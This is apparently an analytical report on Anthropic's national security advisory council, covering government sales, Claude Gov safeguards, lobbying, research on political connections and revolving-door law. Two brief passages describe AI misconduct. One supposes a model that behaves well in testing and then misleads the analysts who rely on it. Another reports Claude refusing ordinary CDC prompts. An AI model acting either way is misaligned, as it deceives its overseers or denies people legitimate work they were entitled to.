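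Toh also doubts that autonomous weapons can tell military targets from civilians well enough to comply with the laws of war. If he is right, they couldn't be deployed responsibly, and the useful advice would be to refuse. Amodei comes close to this position for today's models but leaves open that better ones could change his mind.

Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Hendrix interviewed alongside Toh, did not understand how Anthropic would find out whether its software was supporting mass surveillance. Claude could be built into the products of data brokers or companies that analyze license plates or police body-camera footage, and the government could buy the results. A former intelligence official could tell Anthropic which of these routes agencies use, but that would help much less with a company several steps removed from Anthropic than with direct customers. Duffy thinks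 Americans need much stronger privacy laws.

She wanted AI companies and the military to work together as closely as possible, to be open about whether the technology is safe enough for use in conflict, and to keep its use within the law. This is a good outside argument for something like the council, although she was not discussing it. Her emphasis on openness fits less well with the council, which has published no advice.

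The council has no AI researchers, which also limits what it can advise on. Amodei refuses fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thinks the models aren't reliable enough. Testing that claim requires measuring how often a model makes mistakes and whether it makes more of them in unfamiliar conditions. It also requires checking whether the model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend. A former deputy director of the CIA can explain the consequences of a false warning of an attack, but not how likely Claude is to produce one.

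In the council's defense, deciding whether a model is reliable enough requires knowing what it will be used for. An error rate that is tolerable when Claude sorts documents could be disastrous when it identifies targets, and former officials are well placed to explain the difference. The nuclear classifier came from this kind of cooperation. The NNSA knew which questions were dangerous, and Anthropic knew how to build and test a system that recognized them.

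But the classifier dealt with dangerous users, and the NNSA could describe in advance what a dangerous question looks like. Alignment is harder to handle this way. If a model behaved well in testing and then misled the analysts who relied on it, no agency would have a list of warning signs to give Anthropic. Anthropic would need its own researchers, or outside specialists in testing models, to find the problem.

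## The view that the council helps Anthropic sell to the government

On the commercial view, Anthropic recruited former heads of agencies mainly because they know how agencies choose what to buy. The first task Anthropic gave the council, finding applications, fits this view, and so does the timing. Anthropic announced the council about six weeks after its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and fifteen days after it offered Claude to the whole federal government for $1. It also tied the council's expansion to the growth of its public sector partnerships.

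The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Recruiting eleven prominent people probably took months, so Anthropic may well have started before it knew how the Pentagon talks would end. Its models were also about to reach many more agencies, which would have increased its need for advice on responsible use. The big deals came before the council, so the council cannot have won them unless some members were already helping informally.

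### Anthropic's federal business before the council

Anthropic entered the classified market through other companies. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for the military and the intelligence agencies, and Amazon Web Services, which runs cloud computing for them. Amazon hosted Claude, and Palantir built it into software that analysts already used. An agency with a Palantir contract could use Claude without signing anything with Anthropic. By July 2025, Anthropic was describing Claude as part of everyday defense work on classified networks. Working through partners is a quick way to enter the market, because they have already spent years getting their systems approved, but it leaves Palantir with the customer relationship. There is no known public figure for what Anthropic earned from the partnership.

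The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, partly through partners' platforms. The date comes from the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit over the loss of its federal business.

Claude Gov has weaker safeguards than commercial Claude. Anthropic runs systems on commercial Claude that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The equivalent system on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the system cannot change how the model behaves.

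The usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners is also looser. By January 2026, it permitted some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations in addition to foreign intelligence analysis. Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were still banned, but only by contract. Anthropic could not enforce the bans technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

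Agencies that used ordinary Claude could run into its limits. In 2025 the model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. The court did not describe the prompts, but questions about dangerous germs are normal at such an agency, and an adviser who knew its work might have predicted that a cautious model would cause trouble. Such advice is one practical way to help "develop" an application, and it benefits both the agency and Anthropic.

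On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes AI across the armed forces, agreed to spend up to $200 million over two years on prototypes. It used an "other transaction" agreement, a kind of contract that lets the military try new technology without following most of the usual purchasing rules. If companies competed for the original award and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can buy the finished product without another competition, and that purchase can be worth much more than the trial.

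The $200 million was a contract ceiling, so the Pentagon had not promised to spend all of it. Under such an agreement, officials typically approve one piece of work at a time, commit money to it and pay as the company delivers. They can stop long before they reach the ceiling. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million, about 1% of the ceiling, when it signed a matching agreement with OpenAI, according to its public notice from June 2025. There is no known public figure for how much the Pentagon paid Anthropic.

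The $1 offer of 12 August, by contrast, was a single deal for the executive branch, Congress and the courts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, negotiated it so that each office did not have to bargain for itself. At that price Anthropic would have lost money on every active user, but such an offer can make commercial sense if staff get used to the product and their agency later pays the normal price to keep it. OpenAI had made a similar offer to executive agencies six days earlier, so Anthropic also risked losing those users if it did nothing. The GSA canceled Anthropic's deal less than seven months later, as Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) recounts, which left little time for agencies to move to contracts at the normal price.

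### How a company gets into this market

An agency's security officials must approve a cloud service before staff can put government data into it. The main route to approval is FedRAMP, a standard review whose results agencies can reuse. The Pentagon adds a scale of Impact Levels, which rise with the sensitivity of the data. In June 2025, Claude was authorized at FedRAMP High and at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which the District Court described as the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified information.

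To do classified work, a company also needs a facility clearance. Anthropic got one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting by the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency. Individual employees need clearances too, and the model has to run on networks cut off from the public internet. Few AI companies own such networks, so partners like Amazon and Palantir are very important.

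These barriers also protect a company that gets past them. In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model (meaning one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified systems.

The agency then needs a contract to pay through. Negotiating a new one can take many months, so officials often order through an existing one. Resellers hold some of these contracts and use them to offer many companies' software. Others are indefinite-quantity contracts, which set terms and a maximum and let officials place orders over several years. A company with an excellent product can still lose a sale because a rival is already on the contract an office prefers.

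The agency also needs someone who wants the product and someone with money that can legally pay for it, and these are often different people. A commander may like a trial but have no budget to continue it. Congress provides money for particular purposes, so an office usually can't spend research funds on routine software licenses, and most funds for day-to-day operations expire after a year. The Pentagon starts planning a budget about two years before it spends the money, so a company that ignores this schedule may finish a successful trial and then wait a long time for its first regular order.

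### Where a former official could help

Patrick Shanahan and Jon Tester could help most at this last stage. Shanahan, the former acting defense secretary, set up an AI center that the Pentagon later merged into the office responsible for Anthropic's July 2025 agreement. He could explain who has the authority to turn a trial into a permanent program, which commands have problems Claude could solve, and whether an objection from a purchasing office is serious or routine. Tester, who chaired the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, could tell Anthropic which part of the budget a product belongs in.

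Neither man would have to contact an official or make an introduction to give this advice. It could be very valuable, because a sales team can waste a year pursuing an office that was never able to buy.

The council's members would have been less useful in getting security approval. Anthropic already had its main unclassified authorizations when it announced the council, and a former senator can't reduce the technical requirements. Dave Luber, who ran cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, would know more about what assessors look for. Jill Hruby could help with the national laboratories, although Lawrence Livermore had decided to expand its use of Claude before she joined.

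Anthropic had an opportunity to use such advice soon after the launch, when it and the Pentagon began discussing in fall 2025 whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. Those talks turned into the dispute that ended Anthropic's Pentagon business in 2026. No known source describes a council member being involved in the talks, and Anthropic is not known to have credited a member with helping to win any contract.

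### What the business was worth

The most natural objection to this view is that the government was a very small customer. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) put the Pentagon contract at about 1% of annual revenue, citing Bloomberg. One investor told Mathews that it was "really just one contract". A few days earlier, Fortune (2026) judged that losing the $200 million contract would not be a huge blow to a company reportedly on course for at least $18 billion in revenue that year.

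The 1% figure compares a two-year ceiling with a single year's revenue. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount evenly, it would have paid $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of that revenue. But that calculation leaves out sales to other agencies, sales through partners and any further Pentagon contracts.

Anthropic's executives gave fuller figures in sworn court filings in March 2026. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, then head of public sector, expected public sector annual recurring revenue to exceed $500 million in 2026. Annual recurring revenue is what customers would pay over a year if their current contracts continued. More than $150 million of such revenue came from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. $500 million is almost 3% of $18 billion, which is still small, but several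 times what the July agreement alone could have brought in.

Ramasamy also said that Anthropic's annualized public sector revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company projected multiple billions of dollars in such revenue within five years. These figures deserve some caution because Anthropic was trying to convince a court that the government had seriously harmed it, and so had a reason to present the lost business as large. The one-month increase may also reflect one or two big contracts.

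The rest of the company then grew much faster than these forecasts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a pace of $500 million in less than three days. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters report on the October 2026 share prospectus, gives no updated figure for government revenue, so the March filings still provide the best known estimate.

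However, Anthropic's motive in August 2025 depended on what it knew then. The company said that month that its revenue was running at just over $5 billion a year. Spread over two years, the Pentagon ceiling would have been worth about 2% of that annually. This is modest for a single customer, but the government spends heavily on technology and had only begun to buy this kind of AI. An advisory council costs little compared with training a model, so recruiting people who understood the buyer made commercial sense if there was a reasonable chance of a business worth billions.

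Government work can also win other customers. Defense contractors put Claude into products they sell to the government, so agency approval makes Claude more valuable to those contractors. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told the court that the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. A bank might treat a Top Secret clearance as a sign that someone competent has examined the company, though there is little direct evidence that this has brought Anthropic any business.

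Most of the available evidence is about what happened to Anthropic's business when the government turned against it. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, testified that the Pentagon dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. One financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract. A partner replaced Claude with a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

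These losses show that companies care what the government thinks of a supplier, but not that an ordinary federal contract attracts private customers. A formal declaration that a supplier endangers national security is a much stronger signal than the absence of a contract. Selling to the Pentagon also exposed Anthropic to the dispute. Some of the public reacted the opposite way. Mathews reports that Claude became the most downloaded app in the Apple and Android stores in the days after the break, and that Anthropic had a record day for new users. The wider commercial benefit of government work is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured it.

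### The people Anthropic pays to sell

Anthropic has employees whose job is to win this business. One is Teresa Carlson, its first global head of public sector. According to Petersen, she ran federal sales at Microsoft in the 2000s and then founded the worldwide public sector unit at Amazon Web Services, the kind of business that Anthropic wants to build. She took charge of strategy for government customers in July 2026, more than four months after President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, so Anthropic evidently still thought the market was worth pursuing.

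The company has also advertised for someone to run sales to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. *Head of National Security Sales (DoW/IC)*, an undated listing, gives the pay as $550,000 to $700,000 a year, including the commission for meeting sales targets. Anthropic must have written the listing after the council's launch, because it uses the name Department of War. The hire would build a sales team, meet revenue targets and find partners among cloud companies and defense contractors. Anthropic required at least 15 years in sales, an active Top Secret clearance and a record of exceeding targets.

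Most council members would not qualify for a sales job. Shanahan spent decades at Boeing, but nearly all the others built their careers in government. Nothing public suggests that any member has a sales target or earns commission, and the daily work of forecasting sales, answering a purchasing office's questions and closing deals needs full-time staff. This is good evidence that the council is not Anthropic's sales operation, but it could still exist to support one.

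The job listing overlaps with the council's remit. Anthropic wanted a sales chief who understood the missions of defense and intelligence agencies, had relationships with their leaders, and would tell its product planners what customers needed. That last duty is close to the council's task of finding high-impact applications. Anthropic treated this kind of knowledge as part of selling when it described the sales job, which supports the view that the council's knowledge also serves a commercial purpose.

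The council's membership fits this view less well. By Ramasamy's figures, Pentagon contracts made up roughly 30% of the public sector revenue Anthropic expected. Intelligence agencies would account for some of the rest, but the $1 offer covered the whole government. A council designed purely to increase sales would probably have included someone from a large benefits, tax or health agency who knew how it buys software. Anthropic may have considered national security customers more valuable, or harder to win without help. It may also have chosen the members for reasons largely unrelated to revenue.

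Selling is hard to separate from promoting responsible use because Anthropic used its safeguards as a selling point. In its July 2025 statement on the Pentagon agreement, Anthropic argued that its safety testing and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. If customers agreed, an adviser who improved those policies would also make the product easier to sell. Within months, the Pentagon no longer agreed and demanded that Anthropic remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them. It lost the customer by keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which a company that cared only about federal sales would also have given up.

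## The view that the council provides political access

Anthropic kept its two bans and then had to defend them to people with power over its business. On the access view, the council is valuable mainly because it helps Anthropic reach such people and get them to listen.

The argument starts from the harm that government decisions can do to a company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes a scramble to negotiate. A company in that position benefits greatly if it can reach the right official. Former officials know whom to call, and their former colleagues are likely to answer. A bipartisan roster also keeps some contacts in office whichever party wins, whereas a company with friends in only one party will eventually have none there. If this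 is right, the council was worth setting up even if its members never gave Anthropic any advice.

The membership partly supports the point about parties. Three of the jobs on the roster come in Republican and Democratic pairs: senator, adviser to a congressional leader, and head of the NNSA. A group chosen only for its knowledge would not need matching pairs. A more innocent explanation is that a standard with support from both parties is more likely to survive the next election. Anthropic may have wanted the balance for both reasons.

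### Introductions, information and reputation

"Access" can refer to three benefits that work differently. The simplest is an introduction. For example, Jon Tester could call a former colleague on the defense spending subcommittee and ask her to meet someone from Anthropic. This benefit shrinks as the people a council member knows retire or lose elections.

Members can also explain how officials make decisions, such as which aide drafts a clause or whether a department's objection is final, without contacting anyone in government. These explanations overlap with advice that would help Anthropic sell to agencies or write better rules, so evidence that members gave them would not favor the access view over the other two views.

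The council can also help Anthropic through its members' reputations. A Republican aide who thinks of Anthropic as a company run by Democrats may take it more seriously on learning that Roy Blunt advises it. Anthropic gets most of this benefit just by publishing the members' names.

Reputation is therefore the benefit that best fits the claim that the council is useful without giving advice. It also fits the lack of any public record of meetings, but a council that worked hard in private would leave no such record either.

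The roster is less suited to political introductions than it first appears, because its best links to people in power were to congressional leaders, through Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, rather than to the new administration. If Anthropic had mainly wanted access to the White House in August 2025, it would probably have chosen someone closer to Trump.

### Research on political connections

The value of connections is hard to measure because well-connected people also tend to be well informed. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated the two by studying Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. They compared the revenue these lobbyists generated before and after the senator left office. A lobbyist knows as much about Congress the day after the senator leaves as the day before, so a sudden fall in revenue should reflect the lost connection.

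Revenue fell by 24%. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the departing senator was more senior. *“Revolving door” lobbyists* (2010), the economists' column on their earlier results, put the fall at 20%, or $177,000 a year. They took this as a sign that clients pay lobbyists more for "who they know" than for "what they know". That conclusion seems too strong, because the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue. Some of that may have come from other contacts, so the study does not show how much was due to expertise.

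Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013), in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, studied how federal contracts shifted among publicly traded US companies after the 1994 election, in which the Republicans took both the House and the Senate from the Democrats. Companies whose boards had ties to the Republicans saw a large increase in contracts, and those with ties to the Democrats saw a large decrease. The result held after the economists controlled for industry and several other company characteristics.

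Expertise is a poor explanation for this shift, since the election did not change what directors knew about procurement. But some of the shift could have happened because the new Republican majority wanted to buy more of what Republican-connected companies already made. Controlling for industry would only partly remove that effect.

An international study, *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, found that politically connected companies were more likely to win government contracts and won larger ones. Having former military personnel from the buying country in management raised the value of defense contracts by around 40%, and high-ranking personnel had a stronger effect.

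None of this shows that the government got a bad deal. *Political connections of the boards of directors* (Wang, 2014) found that Pentagon contractors with politically connected boards made less excess profit than other contractors. If they were using their influence to overcharge, one would expect them to make more. This may be because former officials dislike being associated with overcharging, or because auditors watch connected companies more closely.

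The study closest to the council's case is *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023), which tracked former members of Congress and senior congressional staff who joined lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. This can be lawful, because someone who spends less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying doesn't have to register. When one of these people joined, the firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10–20%.

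The economists checked whether any extra staff would have had the same effect by freeing up the registered lobbyists' time. Unregistered employees with no background in Congress produced no similar increase. The former congressional officials added about as much revenue as a median registered lobbyist, which is surprising if they spent less than a fifth of their time lobbying. The economists concluded that either these officials are exceptionally good at lobbying or many are breaking the registration rule, which relies on people reporting their own hours.

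Another possible explanation, which would matter for the council, is that clients may pay a firm more because a former senator works there, even if the senator does very little lobbying. The revenue would then come from reputation. The comparison with other unregistered staff would not reveal this, because those staff had no congressional careers to advertise.

Two of the study's examples show how unclear the title of adviser can be. Tom Daschle, a former Senate Democratic leader, joined the law firm Alston and Bird as a policy adviser. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005, but Daschle did not register as a lobbyist until 2016. Newt Gingrich, a former House speaker, received an estimated $1.65 million from the mortgage company Freddie Mac and described himself as a strategic adviser who drew on his expertise as a historian. His consulting firm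 reported to Freddie Mac's public policy and lobbying office.

### How far the research applies to the council

These results probably overstate what an advisory council is worth. A director has a legal duty to the company and a vote on its decisions, and clients pay lobbyists to influence government. Anthropic's council members have no known duty to contact anyone, and most may spend only a few hours a year on the role. The 40% figure is particularly hard to apply because it concerns former military personnel in management. Patrick Shanahan, the member with the most senior Pentagon career, was a civilian official and does not manage anything at Anthropic.

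The two studies of lobbyists also measure what clients pay, not what officials do. A client may pay a well-connected lobbyist for years without getting a law changed. The studies are good evidence that companies value connections, and so that Anthropic might have wanted them, but much weaker evidence that those connections would have influenced officials.

The direction of the findings is more useful than their size. If a connection loses value when the politician leaves, Richard Fontaine's years with the late John McCain would now provide little access, although he has made many other contacts since. The links to Schumer and Johnson would be useful only while those two kept their influence. The findings of *Shadow Lobbyists* concern people from Congress, so they apply to only four of the eleven members.

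The 1994 result also complicates the argument for a bipartisan roster. Companies tied to the losing party lost contracts, so members from the party out of power might hurt a company now, even if they could help it when their party returns to power. A balanced council would reduce the damage when power changes hands, but a company that wanted the most from the current government would choose members allied with it.

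### Anthropic's other channels in Washington

Anthropic was still building up its lobbying when it announced the council. According to Legilist, which compiles lobbying disclosures, the company reported $100,000 in lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2024. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) puts the figure for the first quarter of 2025 at $360,000. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in all of 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026.

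Anthropic (2026) disclosed $1.56 million in lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2026, more than four times the amount a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that it spent $1.97 million in the second quarter. That was more than Nvidia's $1.25 million or OpenAI's $1.2 million, but about a third of what Meta spent.

AI companies' spending on lobbying rose again in the third quarter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a watchdog group. POGO seems to have counted more broadly than The Next Web, whose second-quarter figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*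 (Gold, 2026).

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists seven in-house lobbyists, none of whom is on the council. Several have the kind of contacts that the access view attributes to the council. Benjamin Merkel worked for Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, for about twelve years and then handled Senate relations for the Biden White House, so he closely resembles the lobbyists in the study of departing senators. Justin Maturo was deputy chief of staff to a Democratic congressman until January 2026 and earlier worked at the Pentagon. Mary Croghan worked in the White House and the housing department during Trump's first term.

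The seven lobbied on Pentagon purchasing, supply-chain risk and Anthropic's usage policy, the subjects of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. They reported contacting both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, but not the Pentagon. Tester and Blunt could have helped Anthropic make its case to Congress, which they knew well, but no known source describes either of them doing so.

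Anthropic also pays outside lobbying firms with ties to both parties. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic had paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to two firms founded by Republicans, Acquia Group and Continental Strategy. It had paid roughly a quarter of that to Tower 19, which is aligned with Democrats, and had just hired another Democratic-aligned firm, Avenue Solutions. Congress.wiki also lists Navigators Global as a lobbying firm for Anthropic.

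Some of Anthropic's later choices bring it much closer to Trump than the council does. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* took effect in November 2025, about two months after the council's launch. The firm's lobbyists for Anthropic include Patrick Clifton, who was a special assistant to Trump from 2017 to 2019, and Jake Vreeburg, who worked for the National Security Council and for Elise Stefanik, a Republican congresswoman. Anthropic also hired Ballard Partners, whose founder, Brian Ballard, has raised money for Trump. Susie Wiles, who became Trump's White House chief of staff in 2025, used to work there. Anthropic seems to have used lobbying firms to get the connections its council lacked.

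Blunt chairs an advisory group at the lobbying firm HB Strategies. A link between Anthropic and the firm would be more significant, because it would connect a council member to paid lobbying for the company. No link is known, though only a full search of the firm's client filings could rule one out. HB Strategies advertises that its federal team "opens doors that are closed to others", so it treats introductions as something clients will pay for.

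Anthropic's employees also provide political access, but mostly to one party. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, a partisan and mocking article, lists several people from the Biden White House. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, Elizabeth Kelly advised on economic policy, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, became an adviser to Anthropic. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of hiring liberal staff to promote the Biden administration's AI agenda.

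This gave Anthropic a reason to associate itself publicly with well-known Republicans. The council's five Republicans could have helped it do so, although its five Democrats would have reinforced the suspicions of anyone who already agreed with Sacks.

*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. That is about eleven times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. Public First Action gave $3 million to a group backing Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, but Bores lost to a candidate who benefited from attacks funded by rival AI companies.

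Over the same year, Anthropic moved more of its government relations in-house. *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (Axios, 2026) reported in March that the company was opening a permanent Washington office and tripling its policy team. In August, it appointed Cuéllar global affairs chief. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reports that he answers to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that his duties include finding common ground with the Trump administration. Cuéllar had worked in Barack Obama's White House, but his friend Oren Cass, who founded a conservative think tank, expected him to be open-minded about the Trump administration's positions.

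Cuéllar's background would have suited the council. According to Anthropic, he has served in three presidential administrations and on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. But as an executive, he can speak for the company and make commitments to officials, which an outside adviser normally can't do.

In October 2026 Anthropic was also advertising for someone to run a program for candidates in the 2028 presidential election. *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* (Forlini, 2026) says the job involves mapping the likely candidates in both parties, offering them AI policy education "on equal terms", and planning for the transition to a new administration. The same person would run the company's political funding. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy consultancy, saw the program as a way to start building relationships early with whoever is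 in the White House in 2029.

Through the 2028 program, Anthropic seeks contacts in both parties before it knows who will win. A bipartisan council follows the same logic, so the program makes it more plausible that Anthropic saw the council this way too. But Anthropic gave the program's work to staff, and by late 2026 it had so many other channels that it could hardly have needed the council for introductions. The council would have been more useful for access in August 2025, before Anthropic had most of those channels.

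### Critics and replies

No known critic has accused this council in particular of providing improper access. Luke James's suggestion in Tom's Hardware that members could help Anthropic obtain chips comes fairly close, but he presented it as a business strategy. Jacob Davis's complaint in Jacobin about Anthropic and the security establishment focused on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Other critics have focused on other channels or on the technology industry as a whole. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, wrote of large technology companies that "powerful corporations are buying their way into the room".

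Critics of Anthropic's influence also disagree about what the company wants. Bruce Freed, the president of the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that he had not seen such a formal program for presidential candidates and thought it was meant to shape regulation or hold it off. Sacks instead accused Anthropic of a strategy of frightening people into regulation that would favor it. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, similarly told Earle that a company benefits from rules that hinder its competitors. Anthropic has publicly supported rules that would apply to itself, so it is hard to argue that it simply wants less regulation. Sacks and Lewis could be right even if Anthropic sincerely believes in the rules it proposes, because a rule can both reduce a danger and put a smaller rival at a disadvantage.

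One reply to the access criticism is that Anthropic has a constitutional right to petition the government, which nearly every large company employs people to do. This is a good answer to an accusation of wrongdoing, but it does not address the complaint that people without Anthropic's money or contacts find it much harder to be heard.

Officials also benefit from talking to companies. POGO cites a count of at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress, and few legislators can judge for themselves what a frontier model does or whether a proposed test would work. An adviser who understands both Congress and the company could prevent some drafting mistakes. The information would still come from a company with a stake in the answer, so the argument is strongest when officials also hear from rivals and independent researchers.

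Defenders could also point out that registered lobbyists already do this work for Anthropic, and that the public can see their names, their subjects and the offices they contacted. This makes it less likely that the company set up a council mainly for introductions. But in *Shadow Lobbyists*, former officials who never registered seemed to add about as much as those who did. If Tester called a senator about Anthropic once, the call might not appear in any filing. It would help to know which part of Anthropic the council reports to. A council that answered to the lobbying team, as Gingrich's firm did at Freddie Mac, would look more like a source of political access than one that answered to the people who write the usage policy.

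## What the law lets former officials do for a company

Federal law lets the council's members give Anthropic almost any advice in private, but it limits whom some of them may contact on the company's behalf. A former official may usually tell a company which office to call and what to say, even while legally barred from making the call themselves.

The main statute is section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal law. *18 U.S.C. § 207*, an archived summary from the federal ethics office, explains that the law's seven restrictions limit what former officials may do for an employer, but none bars them from working for any particular employer.

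### The bans on contacting officials

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it bans | Length | Does it cover private advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 207(a)(1) | All former executive branch employees | Contacting the government for someone else about a specific matter they worked on | Permanent | No |
| Section 207(a)(2) | All former executive branch employees | The same, for specific matters under their authority in their last year | Two years | No |
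| Section 207(c) | Senior executive branch officials | Contacting their old agency for someone else on any official business | One year | No |
| Section 207(e) | Former senators | Contacting anyone in Congress for someone else on any official business | Two years | No |
| Section 1045 | Generals, admirals and senior Pentagon civilians | Lobbying senior officials at the Pentagon, or elsewhere in the executive branch about Pentagon matters | One or two years | Partly |

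The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials* begins with a permanent ban. Former officials may not contact the government on someone else's behalf, intending to influence it, about a matter they worked on "personally and substantially" in office. The matter must involve specific parties, as a contract or a lawsuit does, so general policy usually doesn't count. For example, Patrick Shanahan oversaw the Pentagon's first AI strategy, but this ban wouldn't stop him from urging officials to change it.

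The rules on specific matters could affect Jill Hruby more than anyone else on the council. The National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Claude while she ran the agency, which she left in January 2025. If the project counts as a specific matter, as a signed agreement with one company normally would, she may not represent Anthropic to the government about it until January 2027. The ban is permanent if she took a substantial personal part in the project. She may still advise Anthropic privately on how to work with her old agency.

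Section 207 also banned Hruby, David Cohen and Christopher Fonzone from contacting their old departments for Anthropic on any official business until January 2026. Cohen's ban applied to the CIA. The two former congressional aides, Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, would have had one-year bans on lobbying parts of Congress, and those bans had ended by August 2026 at the latest.

### Where private advice is allowed

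Under section 207, a former official who is barred from contacting an agency can still explain how it works, comment on a draft letter or prepare a colleague for a meeting. The main exceptions concern trade and treaty negotiations and work for foreign governments. Members must also keep classified information secret, however long ago they left office.

The federal ethics regulations draw a strict line between advice and contact. A former official who sits silently in a meeting can be making a prohibited appearance. A message sent through a colleague also counts as contact if the former official means the recipient to know whom it came from. Anthropic can benefit from a member's reputation by printing the name on its website, but a member covered by a ban can't have an employee tell the agency that a message comes from that member.

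Section 1045 of the 2018 defense authorization act is stricter and covers senior officials who left the Pentagon after 12 December 2017. The Department of Defense's *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020) applies a one-year lobbying ban to one- and two-star officers and civilians of similar rank, and a two-year ban to three- and four-star officers, the most senior civilians and everyone the Senate confirmed. The Senate had confirmed Shanahan, so his two-year ban ended in June 2021.

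During that time, a former official may not lobby generals, admirals or political appointees at the Pentagon. The ban does not cover career executives, although section 207 may separately ban contact with them. The former official also may not lobby senior people elsewhere in the executive branch about a matter in which the Pentagon is a party, such as a contract. The ban on lobbying outside the Pentagon also covers preparation, including planning, coordination and any research that the person intends for use in a lobbying contact.

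On the Pentagon's reading, a recently retired general may help a company prepare to lobby the Pentagon, but not to lobby the White House about a Pentagon contract. The law firm Wiley, in its alert *2018 NDAA Imposes Sweeping New Revolving Door Restrictions on Lobbying Activities* (2018), read the section more broadly, as covering behind-the-scenes work for direct contacts in general. Wiley wrote this two years before the Pentagon issued its interpretation, but a cautious company might still follow the broader reading.

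Most of what Anthropic asked of the council would be lawful on either reading. A member who tells engineers what an intelligence analyst needs isn't preparing a lobbying contact, even if the product later sells. The Pentagon also exempts both bids that answer a public notice and technical conversations that an existing contract requires. It doesn't exempt attempts to persuade a senior official to award a new contract.

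Section 1045 has no penalty of its own. Critics disagree about whether it is too strict or too weak. IDA, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, called it the most problematic of the ethics rules it reviewed. Its researchers thought the ban on behind-the-scenes help did little to prevent improper influence. They also thought the law barred former officials from lobbying people outside the Pentagon with whom they often had no earlier relationship.

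In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to drop the ban on preparation and to limit the two-year ban to a person's former agency or office. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more* reports that the department wanted easier access to its former staff's expertise and considered the ban on preparation hard to enforce. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute replied that "consulting" behind the scenes is a well-known way to get around cooling-off periods. A similar proposal failed in 2020. The House passed its 2027 defense bill in July 2026, and in September POGO expected talks on reconciling it with the Senate's version to start soon. It is unclear whether the final law will include the Pentagon's proposal.

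### Blunt, Tester and Luber

These rules apply differently to three of the members, depending on when they left government. No known source describes any of the three contacting an official for Anthropic, so the following is only an interpretation of what the rules allowed each of them to do.

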